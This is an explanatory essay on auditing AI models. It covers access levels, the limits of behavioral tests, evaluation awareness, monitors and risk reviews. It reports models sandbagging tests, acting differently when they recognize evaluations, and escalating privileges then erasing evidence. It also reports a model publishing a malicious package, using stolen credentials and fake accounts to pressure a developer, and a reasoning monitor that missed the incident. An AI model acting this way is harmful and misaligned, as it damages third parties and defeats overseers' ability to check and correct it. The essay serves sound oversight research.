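The researchers who ran the 113 tasks were not surprised by their result. Both kinds of probe learned from the same labeled examples, and when there are plenty of those, a sparse autoencoder's features add little. A company that wants to detect a known kind of request, and can label enough examples of it, should therefore use an ordinary probe. But the argument for sparse autoencoders was always that they might find features nobody had thought to label. The evidence on that is mixed. They clearly helped in the AI regulation case, but helped little or not at all in AuditBench as a whole, the hidden-motivation test and the study of natural faults.

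Having a model read the input is also a strong baseline, and it gets stronger as models improve. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3 8B, a small model, guessed an essay writer's native language better from a natural language autoencoder's texts than from the essay itself, so the tool had brought out something the model could not report. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, guessed much more accurately than Qwen3 8B did from the autoencoder's texts.

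Barez and colleagues reviewed whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with failures that behavioral tests miss, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk.

Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders before release, mostly on questions that no other method can answer. Bazzani and Mossing describe two examples. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit that gave it more privileges on a computer, then removed the evidence, and the verbalizer's texts described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Anyone with the logs could see the exploit and the cleanup, but nobody can use the logs to check that motive.

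## What an audit can establish

Anthropic's researchers could run the verbalizer on Claude because they had its weights. An outside auditor has only the access that a developer grants or a law requires. Even an auditor with full access cannot settle some claims, because no record of a model's behavior would be enough evidence.

### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues list the auditing methods that each kind of access makes possible. They describe two levels between black-box and white-box access:

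| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, and try attacks developed on another model |
| Grey-box | Also use limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, to guide attacks |
| De facto white-box | Run gradient-based attacks, interpretability tools and further training on the developer's computers, with no way to copy the weights |
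| White-box | Do all of this and copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Study the training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results |

Gradients make the search for failures much more efficient, as they did when Szegedy and colleagues altered handwritten digits. An attacker can't change a word slightly, the way they can change a pixel, but an auditor who has the weights can slightly change the activations that the word produces. Casper's team expects that a model that withstands these attacks will also withstand attacks on its inputs, though most of the evidence the team cites comes from image models.

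Further training can uncover abilities that safety training has suppressed. When a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, an auditor who can only send prompts may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge. If the model explains it correctly after training on a few examples, it had the knowledge before that training.

Casper's team also gives an example of evidence that something is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only look for flattery in many conversations. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a linear classifier on them to tell whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence than a set of conversations without flattery, but a linear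 classifier would miss the information if the model stored it in some other shape, as some models store the days of the week.

Documents can reveal problems that no set of queries would suggest. Cen and Alur describe how Facebook, around 2017, gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the ranking formula could have asked about the weighting years earlier.

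### The case for black-box access

Cen and Alur nevertheless argue that an auditor needs black-box access before anything else. Documents show what a developer did, but because of underspecification they don't show how the finished model behaves. An auditor can observe that behavior directly by querying the model.

They also see practical advantages. The developer doesn't have to reveal its methods. The auditor can test situations that haven't come up yet, reuse the same test on a competitor's product, and repeat it cheaply when the developer changes its model. For New York's hiring law, which is about selection rates, an auditor may need only queries and a realistic set of applicants.

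Cen and Alur accept that query access is often not enough. An auditor can't learn from queries whether a developer was careful or what it intended, and both matter under much of US law. A test of average rates also won't show whether the system treated a particular applicant unreasonably. Cen and Alur disagree with Casper's team mainly about how often an auditor needs more access, since they think full access to the training process is often unnecessary and hard to apply on a large scale.

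A language model that can recognize a test may answer differently in a black-box audit than it does in use, so one of their arguments no longer holds for every AI system. They argue that employees who know about an audit can change how they evaluate applicants, whereas an AI system's answers in the audit are sure to match its behavior in use. That is still reasonable for a program that scores CVs.

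### Why developers limit access

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or model weights, and anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable secret. Privacy is another concern, since training data may contain personal information. The law supports some limits on auditors' access. Under California's consumer privacy act, for example, the rules on risk assessments do not require a business to disclose trade secrets.

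Casper's team argues that developers can deal with most of the security risk. They can keep the weights on their own servers and run the auditor's programs there, or bring auditors into a secure room on site, as nuclear facilities do with International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. Auditors may be less of a risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. Remote access still needs careful design, because some seemingly harmless outputs, such as the products of weights and activations, could let someone reconstruct the weights.

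These safeguards don't remove a developer's other reason for refusing an audit, which is that it may find something embarrassing or create legal liability. Casper's team expected developers to keep limiting access unless the law required more. In early 2024, the team knew of no outside audit of a leading model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since gone further in a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

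### Claims that behavior can settle

One success is enough to show that a model has a capability. If it breaks into a test server, it can break into servers of that kind, and the auditor doesn't need to know how it did so. An auditor needs more data to measure differences in error rates between groups, but can also do this from the model's behavior alone. Even Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider behavioral tests sufficient for both.

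It is harder to show that there is no difference. In the hypothesis test Cen and Alur describe, data can lead an auditor to reject the presumption that a hiring tool is fair, but can never confirm it. So if a New York auditor presumes that a tool complies, and it does, collecting more data won't produce the statistical significance the city's rules call for.

An auditor can get around this by setting a tolerance and presuming the opposite, for example that a tool's selection rates for men and women differ by more than five percentage points. If the tool selects 100 of 400 men and 100 of 400 women, the observed gap is zero, but at the 5% level the data are still compatible with a true gap of 5.04 points, so the auditor cannot reject the presumption. If it selects 250 of 1,000 in each group, the largest compatible gap is 3.2 points, and the auditor can reject it. The auditor can settle the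 claim "No gap above five points among applicants like these" by observing the tool's behavior, because the claim specifies a quantity, a limit and a source of data. The rule of three supports claims of the same form about failure rates.

It is much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. A model that has the capability may still fail a test because the prompt was poor, it refused, or it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that a model could sandbag a test of dangerous capabilities, on human instructions or of its own accord.

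### Two models with the same record

Seth and Sankarapu focus mainly on another kind of absence claim, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose one model has a hidden objective but never acts on it during a test, and another has none. Both give the same answers in every test, so the auditor can't tell from the results which model is which. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that behavioral tests, however well designed, cannot support the claim that the objective is absent.

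This follows if the first model hides its objective perfectly. For a less perfect one, the tests do provide evidence, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Let h be the probability that a model with such an objective would pass all the tests, and assume that a model without one always passes. If the model passes, the probability that it has a hidden objective becomes

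0.1h / (0.1h + 0.9)

If h is 1, the probability stays at 10%, and the auditor has learned nothing. If h is 0.5, it falls to 5.3%, and if h is 0.1, it falls to 1.1%. An audit therefore can't provide certainty in general, but it can still provide evidence unless concealment is perfect.

The auditor doesn't know h and can't work it out from a clean record. Experiments with implanted behaviors give a rough estimate of it. In AuditBench, agents that could only chat with a model missed its hidden behavior in 64.5% of runs, and agents with the best black-box tool missed it in 42%. Using these figures for h would lower the 10% to 6.7% and 4.5%. But a more capable model might hide an objective much better.

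Running more tests may not help much either, because a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize the next. If h were 0.5 for each of ten tests and the results were independent, a model with a hidden objective would pass all ten only about once in 1,000 tries. If the results are correlated, it would pass all ten more often, and in the worst case passing ten tests is no more informative than passing one.

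Seth and Sankarapu partly accept this. They call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't reproduce the check or the evidence is too weak to support it, but they note that a fragile claim may still be true and useful. Their advice that laws should state what behavioral tests can and can't establish is sound. Their statement that such tests "cannot epistemically support" these claims of absence is too strong unless "support" means "prove".

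They want auditors to examine models' internals as well. They cite linear probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If an answer had a 10% chance of being deceptive, a clean result from such a probe would lower that to between 0.1% and 0.6%. That is far better than the AuditBench figures, but it comes from scenarios where the researchers knew which answers were deceptive. The probe's output, too, could be the same for a model with an unfamiliar kind of deception as for a model with none.

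Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal. Their answer is to combine three kinds of evidence about a claim:

- A linear probe has to detect when the property is relevant, with an AUC of at least 0.95.
- The developer has to identify parts of the model whose removal clearly weakens the behavior.
- A comparison with the model before safety training has to show that the training produced the relevant direction or circuit.

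An independent auditor would repeat all three checks in a secure computing environment and publish the result, even if the checks failed. Agreement among three methods is stronger evidence than a result from one, although all three could miss the same thing. The pilot covers only claims that an auditor can check on a set of examples, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. An auditor can't check that a model has no hidden objective in this way. The proposal would therefore improve the evidence for claims that tests can already partly support, but not for the claims that motivate the paper.

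Seth and Sankarapu also discuss the objection that regulators in aviation and medicine approve products based on tests and structured safety arguments. They reply that engineers know the main ways an aircraft can fail and that physics limits the conditions it will meet, but that neither is true of a leading language model. Others propose to avoid absence claims by designing safeguards that would hold even if a model were misaligned. An auditor could then examine the safeguards. Seth and Sankarapu think this answers a different question, but that question may be more useful to someone deciding whether to let a model run.

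They say they would change their minds if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives with behavioral tests alone, or if internal evidence proved no better than well-designed behavioral tests. AuditBench is some evidence for the second possibility, though its comparison put internal tools at a disadvantage.

### Evaluation awareness

If a model passes a test but would fail in use, the test must differ from use in some way. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition, internal or stated, that it is being tested.

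Anthropic looked for signs that Claude took its situation for a test, using natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activations into readable text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files, the texts showed such signs 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test in its own words. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

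The low figure for real conversations suggests that the tool doesn't flag everything as a test. But ordinary conversations may look quite unlike coding tasks, so real coding sessions would be a better comparison. They would show how often the tool wrongly flags an unusual programming problem as a test. The tool's texts may also be wrong, as in its other uses.

Later measurements are higher, though the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's automated audits, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos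 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, the highest figure AISI reported. The trend extends to OpenAI's models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did.

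None of these figures measures how much awareness changes a model's behavior. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. The direction determines whether an audit makes the model look better or worse than it is outside tests.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports an example of the second case, in a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. The difference seems to depend partly on what a model thinks the test is about. The tests gave the wrong rates but still helped to rank the models, since those that did better in the tests also tended to do better in use.

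This is good evidence against dismissing behavioral tests altogether. But it concerns how often models respect warnings, which OpenAI could check against real use. A developer may have no such check for a hidden objective that a model acts on only in rare circumstances.

### Break-ins that audits did not predict

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access and should retrieve secret information from fictional targets, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

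Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was a simulation.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models had apparently believed their targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

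The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly took the same actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed single outputs from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased toward continuing the task.

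Tools that read activations contributed less, providing only weak evidence that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state. Changing the input and watching the behavior provided more convincing evidence, as with the copyright tag in the horse pictures. An outside auditor could do this without reading activations, but would need the full transcripts and a way to restart the model partway through.

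The same experiments showed that similar attacks had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model had stopped its attack once it recognized that the target was real. This looked like good behavior, but in most of the reruns the model kept attacking.

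Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. As with the barred sevens in the digit example, the failure was easy to find for anyone who thought to test for it. When the researchers built a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, so three runs would have had a more than 99% chance of exposing it. But until then, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its intended limits.

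Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, engaged in such behaviors about 30% of the time. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious in drawing conclusions about real systems from that figure.

A new Anthropic monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact had a similar weakness. Anthropic's tests showed that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the systems were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviors.

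Even the number of incidents found depends on how people searched. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. That search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a filter flagged as suspicious, and found no other case as severe. The larger search is much better evidence that there are no more such cases, but that conclusion still depends on the filter and on Claude's judgment.

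A separate incident occurred during an AISI test that deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

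Both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. This is an example of Seth and Sankarapu's problem, because scores can improve in the same way whether a model behaves better or is more aware of being tested. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to find or create conditions in which the newer models don't recognize the test, and see whether the improvement remains.

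### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low", as ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports. On October 20, METR published a review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's risk report, which examined the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

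METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR could agree that the risk was low without accepting the claim that misalignment was absent, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is not very dangerous whatever its objectives are. Limited capability is also easier to check, since a model that sandbagged a test would have to show the same limits in everyday use. But this reason for calling the risk low weakens as models become more capable, and the judgment would then have to depend more on the evidence about misalignment.

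The review also shows the value of outside-the-box access. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR (2026) also had an unredacted copy when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. In its pilot assessment of February and March, by contrast, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Such a statement lets readers judge how far they can rely on a public report.

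### What laws and agreements ask for

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment of high-risk systems before they go on the market. The provider or an outside body carries it out, depending on the system and the standards available. For the most powerful general-purpose models, Article 55 makes the developer responsible for testing and managing risks. Another article requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the law sets no standard of accuracy for this, so a heatmap could satisfy a lenient reading of it. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues shows that a heatmap may do little to help people interpret the output correctly.

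California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have required third-party safety assessments, but the governor vetoed it, and SB 53 left that requirement out. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

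Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

Seth and Sankarapu compare the access that such rules seem to assume with the access that independent auditors usually have. They judge that outsiders could partly verify the claims under Article 55 if developers gave them suitable access, but that verifying the catastrophic-risk claims under SB 53 requires access that auditors don't routinely have. They acknowledge that these ratings are partly a matter of judgment. The ratings are based on the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025.

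Access has since improved, at least at two companies. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access like that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

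Diakopoulos argues that the right level of access depends on the audit's purpose, and that an audit's strength also depends on the auditor's independence. Embedded evaluators have much better access than an outsider with a chat window. But they are less independent than the resident bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares them, because their access comes from an agreement with the company they are examining rather than from the law.
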